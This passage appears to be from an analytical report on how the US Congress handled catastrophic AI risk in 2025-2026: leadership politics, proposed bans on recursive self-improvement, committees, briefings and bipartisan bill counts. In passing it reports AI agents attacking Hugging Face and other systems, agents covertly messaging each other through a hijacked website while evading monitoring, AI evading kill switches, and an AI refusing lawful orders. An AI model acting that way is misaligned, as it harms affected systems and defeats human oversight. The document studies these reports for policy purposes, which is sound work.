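These are real steps, and they could take effect sooner than any law. Outside audits are also one of the proposed FRONTIER Act's main requirements for large developers. But a company that breaks a voluntary promise pays no fine, and the accord gives the government no new legal power to block a release. Sanders and Casar had unveiled their ban on superintelligence six days earlier, as Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. They wanted penalties because they did not trust voluntary promises.

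Two weeks before the meeting, Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax". He may have come to take some of the risk seriously, or he may have wanted to show voters that he was doing something without accepting new laws. The accord gave Republicans in Congress an answer to accusations of inaction. It could also make a law easier to write later, because Congress could adopt standards the companies had already accepted, much as Thom Tillis had suggested.

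### The contest for majority leader

Democrats won both chambers on November 3, and on November 12 Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the job of Senate majority leader. A week later he made AI a central part of his campaign. "The Senate moves like a glacier compared to the rushing stream" of AI risks, he said (Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). He wanted mandatory safeguards for AI companies, liability for the harm their products cause, and new procedures to keep bills that powerful companies oppose from stalling indefinitely.

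A faster procedure might have helped the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which had spent more than a year in Cruz's committee. It would have helped the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill less. Those three senators lacked only an agreement, since Thune, as majority leader, and Cruz, as committee chairman, already controlled the procedure.

Senator John Hickenlooper sent his letter to both candidates on the day of Van Hollen's news conference. He asked for independent evaluation of AI models, protection against cyber and biological threats, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also raised the possibility of a ban on recursive self-improvement because he worried about AI systems "autonomously advancing beyond our ability to control them", according to his office.

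That sentence is about loss of control, but much of the letter is about other things, including young people looking for their first jobs, families with rising energy bills and farmers short of water. Hickenlooper called the next two years an "audition" for the presidential election and wanted Democrats to be "the party Americans trust" on AI. This appeal to his party's interests is compatible with sincere fear, and it suggests he thought other Democrats would be more likely to act on AI safety if it could also win them votes. He may be right that it could, since Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI.

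Hickenlooper also timed his request well, because both candidates needed support. Van Hollen replied within four days with a public plan that accepted most of Hickenlooper's requests. He proposed mandatory independent evaluations of leading AI companies, a ban on some forms of recursive self-improvement, stronger export controls and a new joint committee, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026).

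Schumer's spokesperson told Giella that the senator had spent months working with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda, so that Democrats could "hit the ground running" in January. The spokesperson promised comprehensive legislation that would address risks to "national security, workers and consumers" and keep America at the forefront of innovation. The statement does not mention recursive self-improvement. The statement's vagueness is weak evidence about what Schumer believes, because he was the favorite and had less need to make specific promises. He had spoken openly about existential risk in December 2023.

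Schumer won on December 1 by 38 votes to 12, but the result was not a judgment on AI policy. He and Van Hollen agree on most issues, and the contest was largely about whether the party needed a new face after Schumer's decade as leader, according to MPR News' *Schumer is reelected Democratic leader, defeating an insurgent challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). Peter Welch of Vermont and Ed Markey of Massachusetts cited change and giving senators a choice as reasons for voting for Van Hollen, Lee (2026) reported in *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer*. The remarks ABC News quoted from the candidates' joint appearance after the vote were about party unity, Trump and the economy.

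Three sitting senators, Sanders, Elissa Slotkin and Jeff Merkley of Oregon, had publicly backed Van Hollen before the vote. Sanders and Slotkin have called for a pause on advanced AI, but three people are far too few to show a pattern, and all three had other reasons to want a new leader.

### Banning recursive self-improvement

In 2007, when few of his colleagues were interested, Brad Sherman described a feedback loop of computers designing better computers. Nineteen years later, the same idea came up in the race for Senate majority leader. At least some senators now seem to believe that the way companies build AI, and not only the products they sell, can be dangerous.

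A ban would need a clear definition, because companies already use AI to do much of their AI research, including, according to Daniel Kokotajlo, almost all of their coding. A law against any use of AI in this research would outlaw what these companies do every day. But a law that applied only when no person was involved would be easy to evade, because a company could have one employee approve every step without understanding any of them.

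Hickenlooper's word "autonomously" suggests a position between those extremes. Congress could, for example, require people to choose the goals of each training run, review the results and be able to explain what had changed. This would slow research, perhaps considerably, but a company that can't explain how its new model differs from the old one probably doesn't control it.

Van Hollen wanted to prohibit recursive self-improvement that could let AI agents evade human controls such as kill switches. His version would leave more research legal, but regulators would have to predict which research could have that effect, and they might find out only after an agent had evaded its controls. Either version would require inspections inside AI companies, since most of this research happens long before a product's release. Neither would bind Chinese developers, though in 2025 they were much further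 from automating AI research than American developers were.

Hickenlooper asked only that his party "consider" a ban, so he hasn't committed to voting for one. The word could reflect doubt about how a ban would work. It also makes the idea easier for cautious colleagues to discuss.

### A select committee or a joint committee

Many Democrats want a new committee on AI, but they disagree about what kind. Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee in September, and Ted Lieu privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. As of September, Hakeem Jeffries, who will become Speaker in January, had not decided whether to create it. In November Hickenlooper suggested a Senate select committee to "complement" the existing committees. By then, Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly in the new Congress, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee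 on AI* (2026).

Van Hollen and Slotkin prefer a joint committee, with members from both chambers. Slotkin (2026) wrote on Substack that she wants it to have "full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". No committee can pass a law alone, so she presumably means the power to write bills and send them to the floor. Her model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which Congress created in 1946. Unlike most joint committees, it had that power.

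A joint committee could save time, because the House and Senate would work on one text from the start. That matters because the technology changes every few months. The committee would also give both parties and both chambers the same briefings, including classified ones. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a joint panel mainly because of the danger from automated AI research, which the think tank considers too urgent for the usual process.

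The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy became a strong supporter of nuclear power, and critics complained that it promoted the industry it was supposed to oversee. Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee would face similar pressure, since its members would deal constantly with a few very wealthy companies and might come to see the industry's success as their own.

A select committee would be easier to create, because one chamber can set it up alone. But if it could not write bills, it would mostly hold hearings and publish recommendations, and Congress already has many of both. The Senate working group's roadmap and the House task force report were careful but led to few binding rules.

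Some members have privately objected that a new panel would clash with existing committees over jurisdiction, Solender reported, although most of his sources thought the idea had wide support. The objection is partly about power, because the chair of Senate Commerce decides the fate of more AI bills than any other chair, and the Democrat who takes over in January would have to share that influence. Van Hollen tried to satisfy both camps by proposing a joint committee and promising existing committees a larger role in oversight. That might have won him votes, but a new committee that shares its subject with existing ones could become another place for bills to stall.

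Members can support a new committee without agreeing about the danger. A member who fears extinction may want a committee that can act quickly, while a member with no firm opinion can support it to put off forming one. The wide support is therefore good evidence that members find the current system inadequate, but weak evidence that they would vote for strict rules.

### Slotkin's call for a pause

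Five days after Schumer's victory, Slotkin said the country should immediately pause work on the most advanced AI models, along with new data centers and sales of powerful chips to China. She had not called for a pause before, according to *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026). Sanders had already proposed most of this, but Slotkin is a former CIA analyst from a closely divided state, and she argued for it on national security grounds.

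Stopping chip sales would partly answer the objection that a pause would let China catch up, though Chinese developers could get around the halt in the same ways as existing export controls. Under Slotkin's plan, American companies would pause at once, while their Chinese rivals could continue with the chips they already had. The United States would also lose the option of offering to resume sales in exchange for Chinese limits.

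Slotkin proposed the pause before her party took control, when there was no prospect of an immediate vote. "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing," she told Popli. Even in the new Congress, a pause would need some Republican votes in the Senate, and President Trump would almost certainly veto it. She may be asking for a pause in the hope of getting a joint committee or mandatory testing. But if she only wanted leverage, she could have made a less radical demand, and a pause on data centers could be unpopular with the construction unions that matter in Michigan. That political risk makes it more likely that she believes the danger is serious.

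## How members and their staff learn about AI risk

The person who advises a member of Congress on AI usually covers several other subjects. Sara Jacobs's adviser also handles energy, the environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. A staffer who supports the AI work of Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat in the Senate, also covers space, banking, public safety and immigration. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the program for a three-day course at Stanford University that August, lists both among 24 staffers. Someone with six subjects can't read many technical papers, so what they learn about AI depends a lot on who else explains it to them.

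### Congress's own experts

An office can ask the Congressional Research Service about AI risk. The service has roughly 600 employees and works only for Congress. Its analysts answer questions confidentially and publish general reports, including an overview of AI in August 2023. They describe policy options without recommending any, which helps both parties trust them. A member who asks whether Geoffrey Hinton is right about the risk of human extinction from AI will probably get a fair summary of the disagreement.

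The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, also assesses new technologies. In an April 2025 study of generative AI, it wrote that definitive statements about the risks were difficult to make, partly because developers did not disclose some key technical information. GAO can get records from federal agencies, but it generally can't make a private company hand over its test results.

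Until 1995 Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, with about 140 staff and a board divided equally between the parties. A new Republican majority closed it to save about $22 million a year. Its studies often took a year or more, which would be too slow for much of AI policy. But members could also have called its experts with quick questions, which many offices now take to people outside Congress.

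### Fellows and training

TechCongress and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, two nonprofits, place people with technical or policy expertise in congressional offices, usually for about a year. The office gets an expert without paying a full salary.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy had once given money to OpenAI and had personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. Critics said the fellows would shift attention from present harms to licensing rules that might favor those companies. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the program pushed a particular agenda. Two months later Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund a different group of AI fellows,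 placed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

The denials and the suspicions are both hard to test. A funder doesn't need to tell fellows what to say if it pays for people who already share its priorities. But offices choose their fellows and can ignore their advice, so a member who already worries about extinction may pick a fellow who shares that worry. Congress could avoid much of the problem by paying for its own experts.

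Short courses reach more offices. The Stanford course had places for staff of Ted Cruz, Maria Cantwell, Josh Hawley, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who disagree widely on AI policy. Its schedule had 15 classroom sessions, including one each on reducing risk, governance and AI agents, and others on subjects such as health care, robots, schools and energy. No session title mentioned loss of control, though speakers may have discussed it.

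Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a keynote speaker at a dinner on "U.S.-led innovation". Huang knows a great deal about AI chips, but his company sells them and could lose billions of dollars if export controls were tightened. Hawley's adviser, who came to AI from law and finance, reported a special interest in "AI alignment and control". That interest appeared in the program before the course began, so the course can't have caused it.

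### Companies, campaigners and voters

Semafor reported that in September 2026 AI companies and advocacy groups were giving Senate staff comments on the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar bill while the public still could not read it. Staff need this kind of help, because an engineer can tell them that a proposed test is impossible and a campaigner can point out a loophole. But when the comments are private, neither has to respond to what the other says.

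OpenAI remained the most supportive of the talks, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). It had its own reasons to support them, since it wanted national rules built around requirements it said it already met, and its president was funding a political group that opposed state regulation, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. Such reports contain little about what a company's lobbyists said.

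Campaign donations can also help people get a meeting. In a study published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a group request meetings with 191 congressional offices, and told only some offices that the attendees were campaign donors. Senior officials were available more than three times as often when they knew they would be meeting donors.

Elizabeth Warren complained that NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang had declined to testify at a public hearing on AI in June 2026 but had time for a private dinner with Republican senators. She said he "can't find even an hour to answer questions from Congress in public" (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO's Private Dinner with Republican Senators*).

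Bernie Sanders, a critic of the industry, also met privately with OpenAI's Sam Altman that same month for an hour to discuss public ownership of AI, according to *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting* (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026).

Some events are held mainly to promote one view. In April 2026 four Republican senators spoke at an event run by the conservative company Townhall Media. The event's organizer told The Washington Times (2026) that the goal was to counter the fear of AI coming out of Washington.

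Members also learn from the news and from voters. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that leading Democrats called for new restrictions in November 2026, after Axios reported on safety alarms inside AI companies. Blumenthal said in 2023 that people in Connecticut kept telling him AI was scary. Senators can learn from voters that ignoring AI might lose them votes, but not how likely an AI is to escape.

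### The April 2026 roundtable

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". The members met company executives, academics and policy experts shortly after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model. Office of Rep. Dave Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report on the California Democrat's website, describes what each of them was worried about:

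- James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, feared that federal workers were putting sensitive government data into chatbots.
- William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal to make pornographic images of real people with AI.
- Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised the use of AI in the war with Iran, and its energy use.
- John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might stop American forces from using lethal force because it judged the action immoral.
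- Min feared "a revolution on our hands" if Congress did not prepare for the effects on people in members' districts.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, was more enthusiastic. He compared one company's automated manufacturing to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

Then Eli Crane asked the panel whether the AI race might lead to humanity's destruction. Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Hodan Omaar worked, replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us." But he wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research" because people needed to know much more about how the models worked. Mark Beall warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not deal with the main national security concerns.

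Crane asked a good question, and Atkinson's answer was more useful than it sounds, because Atkinson doubted the catastrophe but still supported research to prevent it. To judge whether Atkinson was right, Crane would also have needed to ask what evidence would change Atkinson's mind, or why an AI that resisted its operators would fail.

McGuire's fear resembled Crane's, because an AI that refuses a lawful military order on moral grounds is also acting against its operators' intentions. Training a model to obey every order would reduce McGuire's problem but make the model more useful to a terrorist who stole it. The roundtable covered too many subjects for members to work through a tradeoff like this.

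The meeting did show what members were thinking, including their low opinion of Congress. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he didn't "have faith in this institution" to set sensible limits on AI.

### Sanders's briefings

Sanders had been meeting researchers who fear AI for almost a year before he briefed other senators. On November 18, 2025, he discussed the dangers with Hinton at Georgetown University. On April 29, 2026, he held a public panel with four experts, two of them from China.

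In April, Sanders compared AI to "a runaway train with no brakes" and said there had been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat*. He was exaggerating, since Blumenthal had held a hearing in July 2023 and Schumer had hosted a doomsday forum, but few senators had taken part in either.

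All four panelists agreed that warnings like Hinton's were not overstated. Hinton put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, put it higher. A skeptic on the panel could have made them defend those numbers. Responsible Statecraft reported that the audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists. Many of the activists probably agreed with Sanders already.

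Most of the public criticism was about the Chinese guests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for inviting foreigners to advise on American rules. Sanders replied that if President Trump could meet President Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Hearing Chinese scientists describe the risk is useful for members who doubt that anyone in China worries about it, though two academics can't tell them what the Chinese government would do.

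The September 16 briefing was private and open to senators of both parties. The organizers scheduled an hour for Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They invited no one from the leading AI companies to speak, while Schumer had filled much of his first forum with executives. The Next Web described the three speakers as having no direct stake in how the rules were written. None of them had a product to protect, but Tegmark's institute campaigns for stricter rules.

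Cotra had the most to add because she could describe how AI agents had behaved in a real attack, while senators could already read Hinton's forecasts in the news. Her kind of work looked more important because of another recent incident, in which OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website and used it to leave messages for each other. According to The Next Web, no monitoring system caught them, and two outside researchers found the messages by searching the internet. A senator who heard this might reasonably ask how many other incidents have gone undetected.

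The briefing has no official transcript or attendance list, so the public can't tell which senators came or what they asked. Tegmark, who was there, said afterward that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously (Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but he had reason to call the briefing a success. When Sanders unveiled his superintelligence ban a week later, Roll Call named no other senator as a sponsor. The briefing produced no visible support for Sanders's bill, though it may have made some senators more willing to support a milder one.

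### A study of the "Oversight of AI" hearings

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied a more public source of information, the six AI hearings that Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings had 21 witnesses and produced about 15 hours of recordings. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented. She then marked passages of one to six lines, grouped them into themes and wrote notes on the ideas about AI that participants seemed to share.

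She found that senators adopted three ideas that industry witnesses often expressed. The first two were that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop its development. The third, which she calls "AI nationalism", was that American companies were building AI that served the country's values, so heavy regulation would be un-American. She argues that these ideas made strict rules seem impossible or unwise and drew attention away from harms such as discrimination and pollution.

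Her best evidence is about how claims lost their qualifications. In May 2023 Altman said he hoped AI would one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't do so yet. In July Blumenthal included curing cancer in a list of AI's "enormously productive uses", without saying that this was only a hope.

Other examples don't show who influenced whom. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and then Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, using the same metaphor. But Booker used it in May 2023, four months before the executive did, so he can't have got it from him. Leach also argues that Blumenthal was unwilling to limit AI companies' power because he believed a pause was impossible, but Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing AI companies in September 2023.

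Leach's count of industry witnesses is also doubtful. She writes that industry representatives "made up ten of sixteen participants", or about 63 percent, but her appendix lists 21 people and classes only eight, or 38 percent, purely as members of the technology industry. Adding Gary Marcus and Bengio, whom she classes as both academics and industry, would bring the count to ten, but Bengio came to warn senators about rogue AI.

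Leach reports no second reader and doesn't count how often each idea came up. Another researcher might have marked different passages, or found just as many senators repeating warnings. Leach looked for ideas that favored the industry, and catastrophic risk is not one of her three themes, even though several witnesses discussed it at length. Her study is good evidence that senators picked up some of the industry's optimism, but it doesn't show whether they picked up more of that than of Bengio's fear. A stronger study would have two people code every statement independently and record whether each senator expressed an idea before or after a witness did.

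### Do members change their minds?

Members often choose sources they already agree with. Sherman recommends a book whose argument resembles his own 2007 speech, and Don Beyer was already interested in AI when he took up machine learning. Committee majorities also choose witnesses they agree with. At a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing in September 2025, all three Republican witnesses argued for overriding state AI laws, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025). But a chair may invite friendly witnesses to persuade colleagues or the public, so the choice of witnesses is weak evidence that the chair has stopped learning.

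Some members also appear to have changed their views. In 2023, Blumenthal focused on jobs at his first hearing and on loss of control at his second, after reading the second panel's written testimony. Cruz mocked talk of killer AI in 2023 but was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk in 2026. Neither case proves that a briefing caused the change, because AI improved and public opinion shifted in the meantime.

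The events of 2026 suggest that members' attention matters as much as the information they receive. On September 4, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, Congress was focused on other matters, according to Irwin (2026) in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*. A rush of calls for action came the next week, after Jacob Coxon's resignation. The earlier silence was partly due to the Senate's recess, which lasted until September 14.

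Information can change legislators' votes, at least when it concerns what voters think. In an experiment published in 2011, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexico voters about a spending proposal and gave a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. But a forecast about superintelligence is much harder for a legislator to check than a local poll, and it may matter less for reelection.

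A similar test on AI would be fairly easy. If a course like Stanford's had more applicants than places, its organizers could choose staffers by lottery. Researchers could then check whether members whose staffers won places cosponsored different bills over the next year from members whose staffers missed out.

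## How partisan the positions are: speech, signatures and votes

Neither chamber has held a recorded vote on a bill mainly about catastrophic AI risk, so nobody can compare the parties by their votes on it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on an AI measure in 2025, but that vote was about whether states could regulate AI. Other evidence comes from what members say about AI and from the bills and letters they sign.

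### What members say

A writer on the forum LessWrong used AI to survey all of Congress for a few hundred dollars. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, searched the web for each member's public statements. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored members on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how much they focused on China. The writer compared these scores with ideology data from GovTrack, which places members on a left-to-right scale based on the bills they cosponsor. The survey was done sometime between late September 2025 and June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

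Claude found no substantial quotes about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Roughly 20 of the others took AGI seriously, and as a group they did not clearly lean left or right. The writer named 21 of them: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders.

These 21 members differ much more in what they fear. The writer described ten of the 11 on the Democratic side, counting Sanders, as at least somewhat concerned about safety, but only four of the ten Republicans: Josh Hawley, Nathaniel Moran, Mike Rounds and, with a "maybe", Dan Crenshaw of Texas. The other six Republicans cared mainly or only about the race with China, as did one Democrat, Elissa Slotkin. Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, noted that some of AI's creators called it an existential threat and said, "We might want to listen." Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if America fell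 behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison."

The pattern was weaker across Congress as a whole. The writer thought the graph of existential concern looked mostly like noise, although most of the members with the highest scores were Democrats. Members of both parties talked a lot about China, but the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive ones to focus only on it.

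Some of the party gap may come from how the writer measured concern. The instructions reserved the top score on existential risk for people who thought AI threatened humanity and "not just the US". That separates fear of extinction from fear of China, but it gives a low score to someone who worries about an AI-made pandemic and calls it a national security problem. Republicans often talk this way. In May 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Trump administration officials about "novel security threats" from advanced AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model, according to his office's *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (2026). He thought advanced AI could be dangerous, but a search for mentions of human extinction would probably miss him.

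The labels are also rough. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, is labeled as focused on the AI race, although he said that "maybe humankind would've been better off" without discovering AI. Jill Tokuda's label is based on very few statements. The writer checked some of the scores and found them reasonable but noisy. If GPT-4o could tell who was speaking, the member's party may also have influenced the score. Two people could test this by scoring a sample of quotes with the names removed.

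The graphs omit the 151 members without quotes. Some may have no interest in AI, while others may be worried but unwilling to contradict their party's leaders. If those reasons differ between the parties, leaving out the silent members distorts the comparison.

The survey also became outdated quickly. In December 2026, Slotkin called for a pause on advanced AI. Ted Cruz and Anna Paulina Luna are not among the 21, but by September 2026 both wanted Congress to act on AI.

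Academic research offers only indirect evidence. For *C-QUERI* (2025), Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar collected transcripts of 16,130 committee hearings and trained software to predict members' party from their questions. The software was right 59 percent of the time, which they report as 8 percent better than always guessing the more common party. Its accuracy ranged from little better than chance in some committees to more than 70 percent in others.

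The study used transcripts gathered in April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and covered hearings on every subject. Its results suggest that most questions reveal little about a member's party, but they don't show whether this is true of questions about AI. Someone could run the same software on the AI hearings of 2023 and 2026 to see whether party had become easier to guess from members' questions. At the June 2025 House hearing on China, two Democrats and two Republicans raised the danger of AI acting against people's wishes, but four members are too few to settle whether questions about AI reveal party.

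### What members sign

Signing a bill or letter is usually a firmer commitment than making a remark, because it ties a member to a particular text. The score 2 × min(D, R) / (D + R) measures how evenly the signers are split between the two parties, where D and R are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans and min(D, R) is the smaller of the two. It is 1 when the parties have equal numbers of signers and 0 when every signer belongs to the same party.

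The AI Kill Switch Act shows how much this score can change. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, with one signer from each party, so it scored 2 × 1 / 2 = 1. On September 15 Suhas Subramanyam and Luna both signed, which kept the score at 1. By October 19 nine more Democrats and no more Republicans had signed, according to the cosponsor list from the U.S. House of Representatives. With 11 Democrats and two Republicans, the score fell to 2 × 2 / 13, or about 0.31.

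The bill's proposals had not changed. A bill with two signers can only score 0 or 1, so its score shows whether the sponsor found one partner in the other party, not whether that party likes the idea. If members signed independently and those of both parties were equally likely to sign, the chance that the next nine signers would all be Democrats would be 1 in 512. But members don't sign independently. Six of the nine signed on October 1, so Lieu or an ally may have recruited them together, and outsiders don't know how many Republicans were asked.

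The table applies the score to the main bills on catastrophic risk, three letters and the House safety caucus. It counts Sanders as a Democrat.

| Bill, letter or group | Date of count | Democrats | Republicans | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | May 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Letter to the National Cyber Director | May 2026 | 16 | 19 | 0.91 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | June 2026 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
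| AI Incident Reporting Act | August 2026 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| FRONTIER Act | August 2026 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Letter asking for hearings | August 2026 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Letter urging House leaders to act | September 2026 | 7 | 3 | 0.60 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | October 2026 | 11 | 2 | 0.31 |
| House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | November 2026 | 21 | 8 | 0.55 |

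Moran's incident reporting bill shows the opposite distortion. It scored 0 in June because he introduced it alone, and 0.67 in August after two Democrats joined him. That is the highest score possible with three signers. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill scored 1 while it had one signer from each party. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined on March 19, 2026, according to the U.S. Senate list, and the added supporter lowered the score to 0.67.

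An even split between Democratic and Republican sponsors can also hide opposition within a party. The six members who introduced the FRONTIER Act in July had all backed the broader draft in June, DLA Piper noted. That draft would also have scored 1, even though the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it. Democrats were splitting between compromise with Republicans and much more sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

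#### Two letters in 2026

Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, led the May letter to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Anthropic had said that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and that more than 99 percent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched on April 7. The signers wanted a plan for handling large numbers of such discoveries. The letter (Office of Rep. Bob Latta, 2026) also asked the government to monitor sudden jumps in AI's ability to help with weapons and conduct AI research, including "successor model development".

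Nineteen House Republicans, including Moran, Jay Obernolte and John Moolenaar, signed a letter that raised the possibility of AI developing its own successors. The letter made signing easier by avoiding any forecast, saying that agencies had to be ready regardless of "how quickly one expects AI capabilities to advance". Members could also sign for different reasons. Latta warned that China would use similar tools against America, while Matsui talked about protecting hospitals, banks and schools, according to the Office of Rep. Bob Latta's *Latta, Matsui, and 33 Members Send Letter to National Cyber Director*.

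The letter's signers didn't ask for any new legal duties on AI companies, and their plan to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models would be voluntary. The signatures show that many members of both parties thought advanced AI could cause serious harm, but they don't show that those members would vote for the same law.

In August, Greg Casar and 18 other Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) described the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as a possible "canary in the coal mine" and wanted Congress to act before "a much larger catastrophe". They also warned about mass unemployment. One signer, Eleanor Holmes Norton, represents Washington, D.C., and cannot vote on the House floor.

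The two letters made different requests, so the fall in the score from 0.91 to 0 doesn't mean that bipartisanship collapsed over the summer. The May letter asked a Republican administration to coordinate its work, while the August letter asked a Republican Speaker to change his schedule and complained that Congress had "completely failed to respond". Republicans who signed the August letter would have been criticizing their own leaders three months before an election. Casar may not have asked any Republicans to sign it. Only one member, Ro Khanna, signed both letters.

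The September letter from Lori Trahan and Don Beyer is a fairer comparison with Casar's because it also went to House leaders and responded to the attack on Hugging Face. Three of its ten signers were Republicans, so some Republicans were evidently willing to ask their leaders for action on AI when they could accept the terms of the request.

The parties probably do differ on the superintelligence ban. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office named no Republican supporter in Congress when it announced the bill, and the pause itself was surely the main obstacle to Republican support. Even Moran and Hawley have proposed only laws that would let companies keep building AI. Many Democrats haven't supported the ban either, so it also divides the left from the rest of the Democratic Party.

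### The Senate vote on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium*. The bill was mainly about taxes and spending, so a vote for it was weak evidence of a member's views on AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted for it, said afterward that she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill.

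The Senate version appeared milder. States that regulated AI would have lost access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. The fund averaged $10 million per state, which California could easily have given up to keep its laws. But some Republican senators feared that the provision would also put popular internet grants at risk, and thought their own states had valuable AI laws, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025).

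Cruz, who had championed the provision, negotiated a weaker version with Blackburn that would have spared some kinds of state laws. Critics objected that states still couldn't enforce a law that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn then abandoned the deal. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*, and that Congress should first pass laws on children's online safety and privacy.

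Early on July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to adopt Blackburn's amendment removing the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove his own provision. He blamed its defeat on opponents including China, California's Democratic governor and a teachers' union leader, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. He did not mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed it.

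#### Why the vote says little about catastrophic risk

The winning side had 52 Republicans and 47 Democrats, so it would score 0.95. But senators agreed less than the vote suggests, because once the deal collapsed, the moratorium was going to lose and its supporters gained nothing by voting for it. Cruz is the clearest example, since he voted with the majority but still wanted limits on state AI laws.

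The senators acted mainly for reasons unrelated to AI escaping control. Maria Cantwell, who cosponsored the amendment, wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes and to pass laws on self-driving cars, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Most of the state laws that senators were defending in July dealt with subjects other than catastrophic risk, and California did not enact its law on catastrophic risks from frontier models until that September.

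Senators' views of the danger also don't determine how they vote. A senator who fears extinction might want states to act because Congress won't, or might prefer a single strict federal law. One who thinks the danger is imaginary might still defend states' rights. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium, and 14 months later he rejected Trump's claim that the danger from AI was a hoax. Hawley, who has held hearings on rogue AI, voted the same way as Cruz, who had mocked such fears.

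The result still affected catastrophic risk indirectly, because a strict ten-year moratorium could have blocked the safety laws for frontier developers that California, New York and Illinois later passed. Those laws are now among the few binding rules on the most powerful models.

#### Later attempts

Republicans tried again within five months. In November 2025 they were promoting new language to stop states from enforcing AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Congress passed the annual defense act in December without that language.

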